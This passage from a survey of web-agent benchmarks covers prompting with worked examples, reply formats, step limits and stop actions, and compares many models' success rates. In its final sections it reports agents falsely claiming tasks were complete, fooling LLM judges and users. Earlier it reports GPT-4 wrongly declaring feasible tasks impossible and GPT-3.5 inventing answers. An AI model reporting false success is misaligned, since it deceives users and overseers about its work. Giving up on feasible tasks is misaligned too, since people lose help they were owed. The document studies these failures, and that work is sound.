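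Synapse, which Zheng and colleagues also published in 2023, used whole trajectories as examples. A trajectory is the full sequence of pages and actions in an attempt. The system stored trajectories in a memory, searched it for tasks similar to the new one, and put their trajectories in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested 64 MiniWoB++ tasks but had demonstrations for only 48, so the system had to use examples from different tasks for the other 16. The average success rate across all 64 tasks was still 99.2%.

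That result also depended on preparation for individual tasks. Synapse could convert a page's HTML into a short list and rewrite the request. For example, it turned a request to choose a date into a series of clicks, including how many times to press the calendar's "Prev" button. Furuta and colleagues count seven types of rewriting, with people choosing the type for each task. This preparation leaves an agent far less to solve than if it received only the page and the request.

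Agent Workflow Memory (Wang et al., 2024) describes a system that writes its own examples. After the agent attempts a task, a language model judges whether it succeeded. If so, the system extracts reusable routines from the attempt, such as finding a place on the map by its name. It replaces the place's name with a placeholder and adds the routine to the prompt for later tasks. Longer routines can then build on shorter ones.

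With GPT-4, this agent completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 23.5% for the BrowserGym agent, Wang and colleagues' main baseline. The success rate was about the same when a fixed rule extracted the routines instead of a language model, so the gain did not depend on a model writing them.

How fair this method is depends on where the routines come from. On WebArena, the agent collected them while working through the test. It never saw the correct answers, but because several tasks share each template, a routine from one task may fit the next two or three almost exactly. Wang and colleagues also tested a subset with no shared templates, and the routines still helped, which is better evidence that an agent can reuse them on unfamiliar tasks.

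### CompWoB and the limits of matching examples

By late 2023, agents with worked examples were close to perfect on MiniWoB++. But they were usually shown the same kinds of task they had to perform, with only the names, values and page details changed. To test how well this skill carried over to combined tasks, Furuta and colleagues built CompWoB, a benchmark of 50 tasks that each join two to eight MiniWoB++ tasks with phrases like "and then". One task asks the agent to tick some checkboxes, enter a password and close a dialog box. Existing agents could already do most of the component tasks easily.

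Furuta and colleagues tested RCI, Synapse and AdaPlanner, which writes its plan as a Python program. No prompt included a demonstration of a combined task. RCI received examples for the first task in the combination, the second, both or neither, and did best with both. Synapse used a different prompt for each task, which made its examples hard to merge, so they ran it with examples for one component at a time and kept the better result. AdaPlanner had examples for only some of the components.

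The comparison also included fine-tuned agents, which were smaller models trained further on demonstrations of the single tasks. Their prompts contained no worked examples. The table gives success rates, and the best agent is not the same in every row.

| Tasks | Agents with examples in the prompt, average | Best of these | Fine-tuned agents, average | Best of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 94.0% | 98.5% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
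| Combined tasks | 24.9% | 28.7% | 54.8% | 61.5% |
| Combined tasks, reversed instructions | 18.0% | 19.2% | 31.0% | 34.3% |
| Combined tasks, stronger models | 42.3% | 56.0% | – | – |

Some decline was inevitable because the agent has to get every part right. If it succeeded at each part 94% of the time, independently, it would complete 88% of the two-part tasks and 61% of the eight-part ones. The actual rate fell much further, to 24.9%, because the agents often failed to combine parts they could complete separately.

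In one failed attempt, RCI had to click button ONE, click button TWO, select three items and submit. In its plan, RCI left out button ONE, tried to type into button TWO and selected a fourth item that the task had not mentioned. All three agents skipped steps. With stronger models, they did this less often and made small slips instead, such as looking for a link called "augue" when the page had "Augue".

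The examples were only partly responsible for this. Combined tasks also have longer instructions, averaging 37 tokens against 8.5 for single tasks, and more deeply nested pages. Success fell as instruction length or nesting depth increased. To isolate the role of the examples, Furuta and colleagues gave RCI two demonstrations of the combined task itself for each of the 20 two-part tasks with easy components.

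| Model in RCI | Examples of the separate parts | Examples of the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 71.5% | 82.9% |

The matching examples added about 10 points for GPT-3.5 and 11 for GPT-4. For GPT-4, this closed about two-thirds of the gap to the 88% expected if combining the tasks added no difficulty. So both models did poorly on combined tasks partly because their examples showed only the separate parts. The choice of model still mattered more, since GPT-4 with examples of the parts did better than GPT-3.5 with examples of the exact task.

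These tests also made the task easier for the agents, because Furuta and colleagues chose the examples by hand, as if a search tool had always found the demonstrations for the right component. A real search tool could return examples of the wrong task, and the results would probably be worse.

### Reversing the instructions

CompWoB also has a version in which the instructions mention the steps in reverse order, with "do B, after doing A" instead of "do A, and then do B". The required actions are the same, but the average success rate of the agents with examples fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. The rate for RCI with GPT-4 fell from 56.0% to 43.5%.

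In one of these tasks, the agent had to select an item and click Submit "after entering the password" into two fields. Synapse selected the item before entering the password, following the order of the words instead of their meaning. Furuta and colleagues think the examples may have caused such mistakes. All the demonstrations came from single tasks whose instructions list the steps in the order they should be done, so the model may have learned to always act in the order of the sentence.

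The explanation is plausible but unproven. The fine-tuned agents had no examples in their prompts, yet they lost more, falling from 54.8% to 31.0%. Their training demonstrations had the same left-to-right order, so the drop fits the idea that narrow examples mislead a model whether they are in its prompt or its training data. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the models of 2023 were bad at understanding "after". Even with demonstrations of the combined tasks, RCI with GPT-4 still dropped from 82.9% to 71.8%.

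### What newer models do with examples

These experiments are dated. Furuta and colleagues ran most of theirs between July and September 2023, and RCI, Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory all reported results with models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Newer models are better at following a written format and often reason without a demonstration, so they should benefit less from examples that teach format or reasoning. Knowing how to do a particular task may still help them. Hints that Nekoei and colleagues drew from earlier attempts raised GPT-5's WorkArena score, though these were lines of advice, not worked examples.

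A more direct comparison with newer models comes from outside web browsing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a tau-bench agent talks to a simulated customer and uses special tools to change bookings or orders. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Because the agent doesn't operate web pages, the results are only indirect evidence about browsing agents.

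The tau-bench software offers four strategies for running the model, and Zhang and colleagues changed only the strategy. "Tool calling" uses the model's built-in way of issuing commands, and "few-shot" adds worked examples. In "act" the model writes its actions as text, and in "react" it also writes out its reasoning before each action. The table shows the success rates on the retail tasks, with the number of tasks completed in brackets.

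| Strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 (11) | 0.667 (10) | 0.667 (10) |
| Few-shot | 0.733 (11) | 0.533 (8) | 0.600 (9) |
| Act | 0.667 (10) | 0.600 (9) | 0.667 (10) |
| React | 0.533 (8) | 0.467 (7) | 0.400 (6) |

The worked examples did not help any of the three models. Sonnet completed 11 tasks with or without them, Haiku completed two fewer with them, and GPT-4o completed one fewer.

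Each score comes from one attempt at each of only 15 tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues ran Sonnet with tool calling a second time, with nothing changed, it completed 13 tasks instead of 11. That difference is as large as the biggest apparent effect of the examples. The results therefore don't show that examples harm newer models, though a large and consistent benefit also looks unlikely on these tasks.

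In the tau-bench sample, every model completed fewer tasks with "react", which has the model write out its reasoning, than with "act" (21 in total against 29). In the 2023 WebArena tests, however, GPT-3.5 did slightly better when the prompt asked it to reason first. The tau-bench sample is too small to be conclusive, and even the largest drop, from tool calling to "react", was not statistically significant for any single model. But the result is a reason not to assume that a prompting habit from 2023 still helps.

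### When the examples come from the test

Another possible problem with the few-shot results is test-set leakage. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which covers nine agent benchmarks, evaluated several models on tau-bench's airline tasks with the official few-shot agent. This agent loads its worked examples from a file in the benchmark's code repository, and that file contained examples from the test set.

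A model that receives a solved test task in its prompt can copy the solution, so its score is weak evidence that it could have solved the task itself. Kapoor and colleagues threw out all their results with the few-shot agent, after spending about $1,000 on the runs, because its examples overlapped with the test tasks. They found the overlap, which the final scores alone would not have revealed, only because they had used a language model to search the full records of the attempts for suspicious behaviour.

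The file that Kapoor and colleagues identified covers airline tasks, while Zhang and colleagues tested retail tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out this difference and advise caution about their few-shot column. If the retail examples also overlapped with the test, the few-shot scores would probably be too high. They were no higher than the tool-calling scores for any model, but with 15 tasks this is weak evidence that the scores weren't inflated.

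Checking for identical tasks would not be enough to prevent such overlap in WebArena. Tasks from one template often need the same clicks, so an example of one would reveal most of the solution to another. A stricter separation would exclude from the test every task that shares a template with an example.

### The costs of adding examples

Worked examples take up space in the prompt. Furuta and colleagues gave RCI examples for at most two components, even when a task had eight, partly because their version of GPT-3.5 could process only about 4,000 tokens at once. Newer models accept much longer prompts, but the scaffold normally sends the examples again at every step. In one version of AgentOccam, an average page took up about 3,380 tokens. A demonstration with five such pages would add about 17,000 tokens to each prompt, or roughly 150,000 over a nine-step attempt. Storing prompts for reuse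 can reduce the price, but the model still has to find the current page among the old ones.

The model may also copy details that belong only to the example. In WebArena's map example, the search box has the number 164. On another page, that number could belong to a different element, and a model that copied it would issue a valid command on the wrong element, which the parser would not catch. This is a good reason to use placeholders, as Agent Workflow Memory does, or to ban element numbers and user names, as Nekoei and colleagues did in their hints. Neither study measured how often agents copy such details, so it is unclear how many failures these precautions prevent.

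Examples can also bias the agent towards the sites and actions they show. WebArena's two examples come from the shop and the map, and they use only the `type` and `stop` actions. Neither resembles tasks on GitLab, the forum or the store's administration pages, which together account for 468 of the 812 tasks. A model might therefore use a search box where a menu would be quicker, or copy the fax machine example and stop at the first plausible answer. Showing more sites and actions might reduce this bias, but each added example makes the prompt longer.

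## One action per reply and a fixed output format

Worked examples show a model the required reply format. Because the parser enforces that format, a punctuation error can cause the agent to fail a task. WebArena also allows only one action per reply, which limits how much the agent can do before it sees the page again.

### How the parser reads a reply

WebArena's reasoning agent has to end its reasoning with a fixed phrase and then put its action between triple backticks. The phrase prompts the model to stop reasoning and give an action. The backticks matter more, since the direct agent's prompt requires the backticks but not the phrase.

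In the invented reply below, the task is to add the fax machine from WebArena's first worked example to the cart, and the button is element 1757.

> This page shows the right fax machine, and I need to put it in the cart. In summary, the next action I will perform is to click [1757], the "Add to Cart" button.

A person would know exactly what to do, but the reply has no backticks, so it counts as an invalid action.

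If the model mistakenly wrote `click [Add to Cart]` between backticks, the parser would find a command, but the scaffold would have no element number to look up. If the model wrote the number of the wrong button, the scaffold would click that button without reporting an error.

Two actions in one reply are harder to handle. Suppose the model wrote `click [1757]` and then `stop [done]`, each in its own backticks. A parser that takes the first action would click the button and drop the rest, so the agent would need one more step to stop. A parser that takes the last action would end the attempt without clicking the button, leaving the cart empty. A strict parser would reject the whole reply. The rule against issuing two actions avoids this ambiguity only if the model follows it.

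### When a format error ends the attempt

Zhou and colleagues ended an attempt after three invalid actions in a row. If the model in the illustration made the same mistake twice more, the attempt would end with an empty cart, and the evaluator would record a failure. This failure would count the same in the success rate as one by an agent that never found the fax machine.

How much this matters depends on how often a model gets the format wrong. If errors occurred at random in 5% of replies, the chance of three in a row within 30 steps would be about 0.3%; at 20%, it would be about 17%. Real errors probably cluster, because the model faces the same page again after an invalid action, so the true risk is likely to be higher.

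The other early-stopping rule ends attempts in which the agent keeps repeating an action. GPT-4, for example, used the correct format but kept typing "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words. Zhou and colleagues stopped early in both cases because the attempts were likely to fail anyway. They don't report how many attempts each rule ended, so the share of failures due to format alone is unknown.

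Google's TEXT-BISON-001 was an exception and had ten retries to produce a valid action. If a model got the format right only 20% of the time, and each try were independent, it would produce a valid action within eleven tries (the first plus ten retries) about 91% of the time.

Allowing retries was reasonable, because a score that mostly reflected missing backticks would be a poor measure of browsing. But only TEXT-BISON-001 had them, which makes the comparison uneven. It completed 5.05% of the tasks, against 8.75% for GPT-3.5 and 11.70% for GPT-4 with the same kind of prompt. Since it came last despite the extra help, its rank is probably right. The gaps are less certain, because TEXT-BISON-001 would probably have done worse without retries, and the GPT models might have done better with them.

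Another option is to return an error message and let the model correct itself. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to order an iPad Pro by typing commands into a terminal. It got the quotation marks in its request wrong and then tried addresses that did not exist. It received an error each time, recovered by writing the request to a file and trying other addresses, and completed the order. With a strict limit on invalid actions, the same attempt might have counted as a failure.

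### Required reasoning and memory

Formats can also require text that the browser never uses, such as the reasoning in WebArena's prompt. This reasoning helped GPT-3.5 succeed on 19 more tasks, of which seven were impossible tasks that it had to recognise as impossible.

Reasoning raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 2.3 points when both prompts included the sentence about impossible tasks, and by about one point, from 5.10% to 6.16%, when Zhou and colleagues removed it. Reasoning probably helped a little, but both gains are less than two standard errors, so these results do not firmly establish that it did.

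A more recent test concerns memory. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, built a collection of nearly 300,000 web tasks for training agents that work from screenshots. They tested the agents on 1,167 tasks, each on a different website that had not appeared in training. Their "memory prompt" requires five parts in every reply, in a fixed order:

1. facts to remember, which the model may add to but not change;
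2. a list of subtasks, each marked as finished or not;
3. the subtask it is working on;
4. a short description of the next action;
5. the action itself, as a structured command.

The simpler prompt requires only the last two. The supplement to *WebGym* gives results for both prompts with the same small model, Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B. Before training, the model completed 26.2% of the tasks with the memory prompt and 27.4% with the simpler one. After reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successful attempts, its best scores were 34.5% with the memory prompt and 31.5% with the simpler one.

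Before training, the extra fields had no clear effect, because the difference was smaller than its standard error. The three-point difference after training is about one and a half standard errors, and Bai and colleagues ran the version without memory only once. The pattern is still plausible. The model's developers supply the simpler prompt, so the untrained model may have been more used to it. Training would then have taught the model to write notes it could use later. If so, a test on an untrained model could make a useful field look worthless.

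### Text commands and structured tool calls

Many newer scaffolds replace the closing phrase and backticks with structured tool calls. The scaffold gives the model a machine-readable description of each command, and the model returns the command's name and arguments as a data object. Developers often train models on this format. Tool calls should reduce parsing errors, but they can't prevent a model from choosing the wrong button.

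There is little direct evidence on whether requiring one action per reply in a fixed format raises success rates. In the small tau-bench test by Zhang and colleagues, the three models did about equally well with tool calls (31 successes in 45 attempts) and with actions written as text (29 in 45).

The nearest comparison for web agents is in *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, including email, file storage and video sites. GenericAgent, the simpler scaffold, has the model write its reasoning and one text action at each step. The other agents are coding agents that companies and open-source developers built for writing software. Kerboua and colleagues connected them to a browser through structured tool calls. Every agent was limited to 50 steps.

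| Scaffold | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro with direct audio and video | 30.3% |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 31B | 30.3% |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% |
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% |

The best coding agents scored 32 points higher than the best version of GenericAgent, but they also used different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in the table that ran in both kinds of scaffold. It gained 18.7 points with OpenCode, almost five standard errors. The gain ranged from 6 points on analytics tasks to 39 on communication tasks.

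Structured calls are only one possible reason for this gain. OpenCode also had a terminal, local files and a tool for searching within a page, and its requests to view a page did not count as steps. Kerboua and colleagues warn that such differences can't generally be attributed to the model or the scaffold alone. An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro* reported 37.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same 50-step budget, so the benchmark's figures changed considerably between versions.

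The records suggest that format errors are now rare with structured calls. The agent triggered OpenCode's handler for invalid calls 12 times in about 8,400 calls with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime, and never with Gemini or Kimi.

### From single actions to whole programs

OpenCode's advantage probably did not come from taking many browser actions in each step. Kerboua and colleagues disabled arbitrary JavaScript in the browser, and with Gemini, 62% of OpenCode's browser calls were ordinary clicks or typing. Other scaffolds let a model write a whole program in one reply.

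*Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, describes such a system from Microsoft Research, with a scaffold of only about 1,000 lines of code. In each reply, the model writes some reasoning and a terminal command, which can run a program that controls the browser through the Playwright software library. One program might open a site, fill in a form, wait for the results and save a screenshot. The model then receives the program's output or error messages and revises the code. It can close the browser and start again at any time because its progress is saved in the code and logs.

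In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to desktop software and tested it on the same web benchmarks. One of them, *Odysseys* (2026), has 200 long tasks that span several websites, such as comparing products or planning a trip. The tasks are based on the browsing histories of 248 people. The table compares the two systems with an agent that looks at a screenshot and chooses where to click. All three used GPT-5.4.

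| Scaffold | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and single actions | 83.4% | 33.5% |
| Webwright | 86.7% | 60.1% |
| CUAWright | 88.1% | 77.5% |

The differences on Online-Mind2Web are less than two standard errors, but those on Odysseys are far too large to be due to chance. CUAWright's gain was greatest on the hardest Odysseys tasks, where success rose from 3.7% to 69.7%.

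These results still don't isolate the effect of writing programs. The code-writing agents could also keep notes in files and read a page's structure instead of only its pixels. Webwright also required the model to rerun its final script and check the result before finishing a task. Webwright and CUAWright both let GPT-5.4 write programs, with a 100-step limit, yet their scores on Odysseys differ by 17 points, so other features of the scaffold must matter a great deal. On desktop tasks, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's average partial score fell from 67.9% to 55.5% when the prompt included an instruction not to change files directly.

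An agent can also do more in one step if it has ready-made routines, which researchers often call tools. A single call might search a shop or create a project. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, tested three such systems on 764 WebArena tasks. Language models wrote the tools for WALT and SkillWeaver, while Hybrid-Agent used the websites' own programming interfaces, which people had written. Each cell gives the success rate without tools, then with them.

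| Model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 10.1% → 22.5% |

The human-written tools helped every model, while the model-written ones mainly helped GPT-5-nano. Lou and colleagues conclude that such tools pass on ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. GPT-4o wrote SkillWeaver's tools and GPT-5-mini wrote WALT's, so neither set could help GPT-5 much. Many of SkillWeaver's tools were also too specific, and the agents never called a large share of them. Lou and colleagues recommend limiting tools to predictable operations and leaving decisions that depend on the page to the agent.

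This shows that a higher-level action is not automatically better. The warning applies to fixed routines rather than to programs in general, because a Webwright agent writes its code for the task at hand and can change it after an error.

Bechard and colleagues give another reason for caution. They gave the same four models 729 tasks in business software, either through a browser or through a terminal connected to the software's programming interfaces. The browser agents issued structured commands such as clicking and typing. Three of the models had almost the same success rate with both methods. GPT-5.4, for example, completed 73.4% of the tasks with the browser and 73.5% with the terminal. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better with the terminal, completing 77.5% of the tasks, against 68.9% with the browser. On GitLab, all four models did better with the browser.

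The difference in cost was larger, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging $3.29 per task with the browser and $0.56 with the terminal. So a strong model can do well with ordinary browser actions if it is given enough steps and a large enough budget.

### What a step limit measures

The number of steps an agent needs depends on how much it can do in each step. Suppose a form has eight text fields and a submit button. An agent limited to one action per step needs nine steps, almost a third of WebArena's limit of 30. An agent that writes programs can fill in and submit the form in one step.

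On repetitive tasks, an agent that takes one action per reply can run out of steps before it finishes. Checking 20 orders takes about 40 actions if the agent has to click to open each order and click again to go back. With a 30-step limit, the agent would fail even if it made no mistakes, while a program could loop through all 20 orders in one step.

Step counts from different scaffolds are therefore hard to compare. The Webwright report gives similar averages on Odysseys for its agent (76.1 steps) and the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6 (81.3), but a single Webwright step can include dozens of browser operations. Webwright's results also depend on the step limit. On Online-Mind2Web, it reached about 82% within 50 steps and gained three or four points with another 50.

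The shared budget in WebArena-Pro has the same problem. Of GenericAgent's failed attempts across eight models, 52.2% reached the 50-step limit, compared with 14.5% for the coding agents. For OpenCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 32.1%. Some of GenericAgent's failures might have become successes with more steps, especially since the coding agents could look at a page without using a step. But an agent stuck in a loop will also reach the limit, so these percentages don't show how many more tasks would have succeeded with a larger budget.

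More flexible commands can also use up steps. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Luna search and browser tools, and it completed 74% of 100 tasks from WebArena-Verified. Its success rate fell when they added terminal-style commands for reading selected parts of saved pages. The agent could find relevant text with these commands, but it often missed the buttons it needed and spent its remaining turns looking for them. The same commands improved its results on a search benchmark, where it only had to collect information.

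### Reasons to keep single actions

The main advantage of single actions is that the agent sees the result of each one before choosing the next. If a click opens an unexpected dialog box, the agent can deal with it, whereas a prepared sequence may continue without doing so. The scaffold also renumbers the elements each time it reads a page, so a second action chosen in advance may refer to an element that has moved or disappeared. A program can check for such changes, but only if the model anticipates them. Kerboua and colleagues found that outdated element references and blocked clicks still disrupted their coding agents.

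Mistakes can also do more damage when an agent acts through code. Lu and colleagues note in the CUAWright report that direct changes to files or settings may be irreversible, and they leave safeguards such as automatic rollback to future work. A loop with a faulty condition could delete 50 records before the model sees any output, whereas an agent that deletes one record at a time has a chance to notice the first mistake.

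Single actions also make an attempt easier to inspect, because the record shows a page, the model's reasoning and one action at every step. When an agent writes a program instead, the record may omit much of what happened unless the code saved it. For Online-Mind2Web, Lu and colleagues had to instruct their agents to log their actions and take screenshots at important points, because the automatic judge needs this evidence. The agent therefore influences which evidence the judge receives. The judge could fail an agent that completed the task but took poor screenshots, or pass one that left out a mistake, though this doesn't mean that the scores are wrong.

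Even Webwright favors keeping clicks and typing, because these actions work wherever a person can work, including on sites that are hard to control through code. It predicts that future agents will write programs for routine steps and return to single actions when a site is unfamiliar or unstable.

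## The stop action and the instruction about impossible tasks

An agent also has to decide when it is finished, whether it issues single clicks or writes whole programs. WebArena's `stop [answer]` action is final, so an agent that issues it at the wrong moment can't correct the mistake.

### Stopping too early and failing to stop

An agent stops too early if it ends the attempt before doing what the task requires. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the task was to find the best-selling product of 2022. The homepage of the store's administration site lists best sellers based only on recent purchases, and the 2022 figures are in a separate report. GPT-4 took its answer from the homepage. The evaluator marks such an answer wrong and gives no partial credit.

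An agent can also stop too early by giving up. If it answers "N/A" to a question it could have answered, it fails the task, just as it would with a wrong answer.

The effect of failing to stop depends on the task. If the task is a question, an agent that never issues the stop action hasn't submitted an answer, so it fails even if the answer was on its screen. If the task is to change something on a website, the evaluator inspects the site, so an agent that makes the change and then keeps acting until the step limit can still pass, though its extra actions may spoil the result. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes an agent that correctly added a new sheet in Excel but didn't report that it was done, and kept pressing the same button and adding more sheets.

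In WebArena, an agent that runs out of steps on an impossible task fails it because it hasn't answered "N/A". Some desktop benchmarks have more lenient scoring. *AnyAct* (2026) uses 198 tasks from OSWorld, 21 of them impossible, and an agent gets full marks on those 21 if its last action is `FAIL`. According to *OS-Symphony* (2026), most computer-use agents output "fail" only when they reach the step limit, so they can get these marks without working out that the task was impossible.

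### Deleting one sentence from WebArena's prompt

WebArena's prompt includes an infeasibility hint, a sentence that Zhou and colleagues added to make the models aware that some tasks can't be done. They call it the "UA hint" (for "unachievable").

WebArena reports that agents in the failed attempts often stopped early because they concluded that the task was impossible. GPT-4 did this on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. The paper attributes these early stops to an instruction that told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible, and reports a second run of the benchmark without it.

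The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks completed, out of 776 feasible tasks and 36 impossible ones. The counts match the published success rates to within about 0.05 percentage points.

| Model and prompt | Hint | Feasible tasks (776) | Impossible tasks (36) | All tasks (812) | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning | Yes | 67 | 28 | 95 | 11.70% |
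| GPT-4, reasoning | No | 101 | 16 | 117 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | Yes | 50 | 21 | 71 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | No | 47 | 3 | 50 | 6.16% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | Yes | 38 | 14 | 52 | 6.41% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | No | 38 | 3 | 41 | 5.10% |
| TEXT-BISON-001, reasoning | Yes | 31 | 10 | 41 | 5.05% |

Without the hint, GPT-4 recognised 12 fewer impossible tasks but completed 34 more feasible ones, a net gain of 22. GPT-3.5 with reasoning recognised 18 fewer impossible tasks and completed three fewer feasible ones, losing 21 of its 71 successes. Zhou and colleagues explain that GPT-4 could still identify some impossible tasks and give reasons. GPT-3.5 rarely did, and tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps.

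Deleting the hint widened the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from 2.95 points to 8.25. GPT-4 completed about a third more tasks than GPT-3.5 with the hint and more than twice as many without it.

The hint made GPT-4 give up very often without making it much better at choosing when to do so. GPT-4 wrongly called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, or about 426 tasks, and correctly recognised 28 impossible ones. Only 6% of these roughly 454 claims of impossibility were therefore correct, compared with 4.4% if it had made them at random.

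However, GPT-4 would have failed most of those 426 feasible tasks even without the hint. It completed only 101 feasible tasks in total without the hint, so it would still have failed at least 325 of the 426.

The hint also gave weak agents an easy way to score. An agent that answered "N/A" to every task without looking at a page would complete 36 of 812 tasks, or 4.4%, if the evaluator accepted every such answer. This figure is also derived, as nobody ran such an agent. TEXT-BISON-001 scored 5.05%, only five tasks more than that agent would complete. With the hint, 28 of GPT-4's 95 successes were on impossible tasks, which make up only 4.4% of the benchmark.

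The human testers also had the hint in their guidelines. They recognised every impossible task in their sample and completed 77.30% of the feasible ones. So the problem was how GPT-4 responded to the hint, which is not misleading in itself.

### How strong the evidence is

GPT-4's overall success rate rose 2.7 points when the hint was deleted, which is about 1.6 standard errors by the formula for independent samples and could be chance. Its success rate on feasible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02%, or about 2.8 standard errors. Its success rate on impossible tasks fell by about 3.1 standard errors, though the formula is rough with only 36 such tasks. Because the gains and losses partly cancel out in the total, the evidence that the hint changed GPT-4's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that deleting it raised the overall success rate.

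GPT-3.5's overall drop with the reasoning prompt is about 2.0 standard errors, and nearly all of it comes from impossible tasks. The gap between the models grows by 5.3 points, or about 2.5 standard errors.

Allowing for shared templates would weaken these results. If outcomes within a template had a correlation of 0.5, GPT-4's gain on feasible tasks would be only about 1.9 standard errors. A task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise, since both versions of the prompt were tested on the same tasks, but the published table has only totals.

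Zhou and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which a model chooses its words partly at random, to encourage exploration. A second run with the same prompt would therefore have given a somewhat different score. They tested GPT-3.5 without the hint at a temperature of 0 as well, which removes most of this randomness, and it scored 6.28%, one task more than at 1.0. The small difference is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence of how much GPT-4's score would vary from run to run.

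### Stop commands in AgentOccam

The AgentOccam experiments show how an agent can go from one stopping error to the other. Yang and colleagues counted the commands each successive version issued over the 812 WebArena tasks.

| Scaffold | Stop commands | As a share of 812 tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated WebArena baseline | Not reported | – | 16.5% |
| Revised action list | 512 | 63% | 25.9% |
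| No scrolling, whole page shown | 536 | 66% | 31.7% |
| Shorter page text | 571 | 70% | 37.1% |
| Selected parts of earlier pages | 801 | 99% | 38.2% |
| Planning commands (full AgentOccam) | 769 | 95% | 43.1% |

Yang and colleagues give no `stop` count for the baseline agent because `stop` is missing from WebArena's official action list.

The other published figures allow an estimate of how often the baseline used `stop`. The baseline issued 4,219 browser commands, or 5.2 per task, but its attempts averaged 6.2 steps. For every other version, the listed commands, including `stop`, add up to the reported number of steps. The baseline's missing step per task is therefore probably `stop`, although some of the missing steps may have been invalid replies or stops issued by the software. If the missing steps were the baseline's own `stop` commands, the baseline, which failed five times out of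 six, ended almost every attempt itself after about five browser commands.

Gemini-1.5-Flash stopped even sooner. On the 190 development tasks, it issued 189 browser commands with the baseline scaffold, about one per task, and more than 2,100 with the revised action list.

With the revised list, GPT-4-Turbo had the opposite problem, and about 300 of its attempts ended without a stop command. Showing the agent selected parts of earlier pages largely solved this and produced 230 more stop commands, but the agent completed only about nine more tasks. Most of the attempts that had been running out of steps would apparently have failed anyway, and the agent now ended them sooner.

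The number of stop commands can exceed the number of attempts that the agent ended. When Yang and colleagues added SteP's hand-written strategies to AgentOccam, the agent issued 1,733 stop commands in 812 tasks, probably because each strategy issues a stop command before returning control to the strategy that called it.

### False claims of completion in newer agents

The closest recent evidence on WebArena tasks is a study by Gan and colleagues, in which people reviewed 102 failed attempts by GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. The agent had up to 25 steps, a structured memory and written guidance for most tasks. The reviewers labelled each failure by the first error that seriously reduced the agent's chances of success.

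The most common error, with 32 cases, was scrolling up and down without learning anything new. In 13 cases, the agent answered before it had the evidence it needed, and in another 13 it ran out of steps before reaching the right page. In one case where the agent ended too early, it entered the dates for a sales report and then stopped without running it.

None of the reviewers' 16 categories covers wrongly calling a task impossible. Even if all 13 premature answers did this, they would make up 8% of the tasks, far below GPT-4's 54.9% in 2023. The comparison is rough, because an agent could make some other mistake first and then give up, but it suggests that GPT-5.5 gives up much less readily than GPT-4 did.

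Agents also seem to have rarely completed a task and then failed to stop. The reviewers could measure progress in 40 of the failures that reached the step limit, and the agent had not completed the task in any of them. But in another attempt, GPT-5.5 had found the answer, a driving time, by the fourth step and then repeatedly wrote the stop action in an invalid format.

A more common problem now is that agents say they have finished when they haven't. In seven of the 102 failures, GPT-5.5 wrote in its notes that the task was 100% complete. *CURA* (2026), a study of warning systems for computer-use agents, reports that 64 of an agent's 71 failures ended with the agent claiming it had finished, and six ended because it ran out of steps.

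*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses "false success" to mean that an agent reports completing a task it did not complete, and measures it by comparing the agent's closing message with the state of the software. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. The rate varied between models from 13% to 89%. It was higher on easier tasks, where agents tended to finish after very little exploration.

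A benchmark counts a false claim of completion as an ordinary failure if its evaluator detects the error. Language-model judges often miss it because they treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. An agent that always sounds confident could therefore score too high on benchmarks that use them. A user who believes the message also has no reason to check the work.

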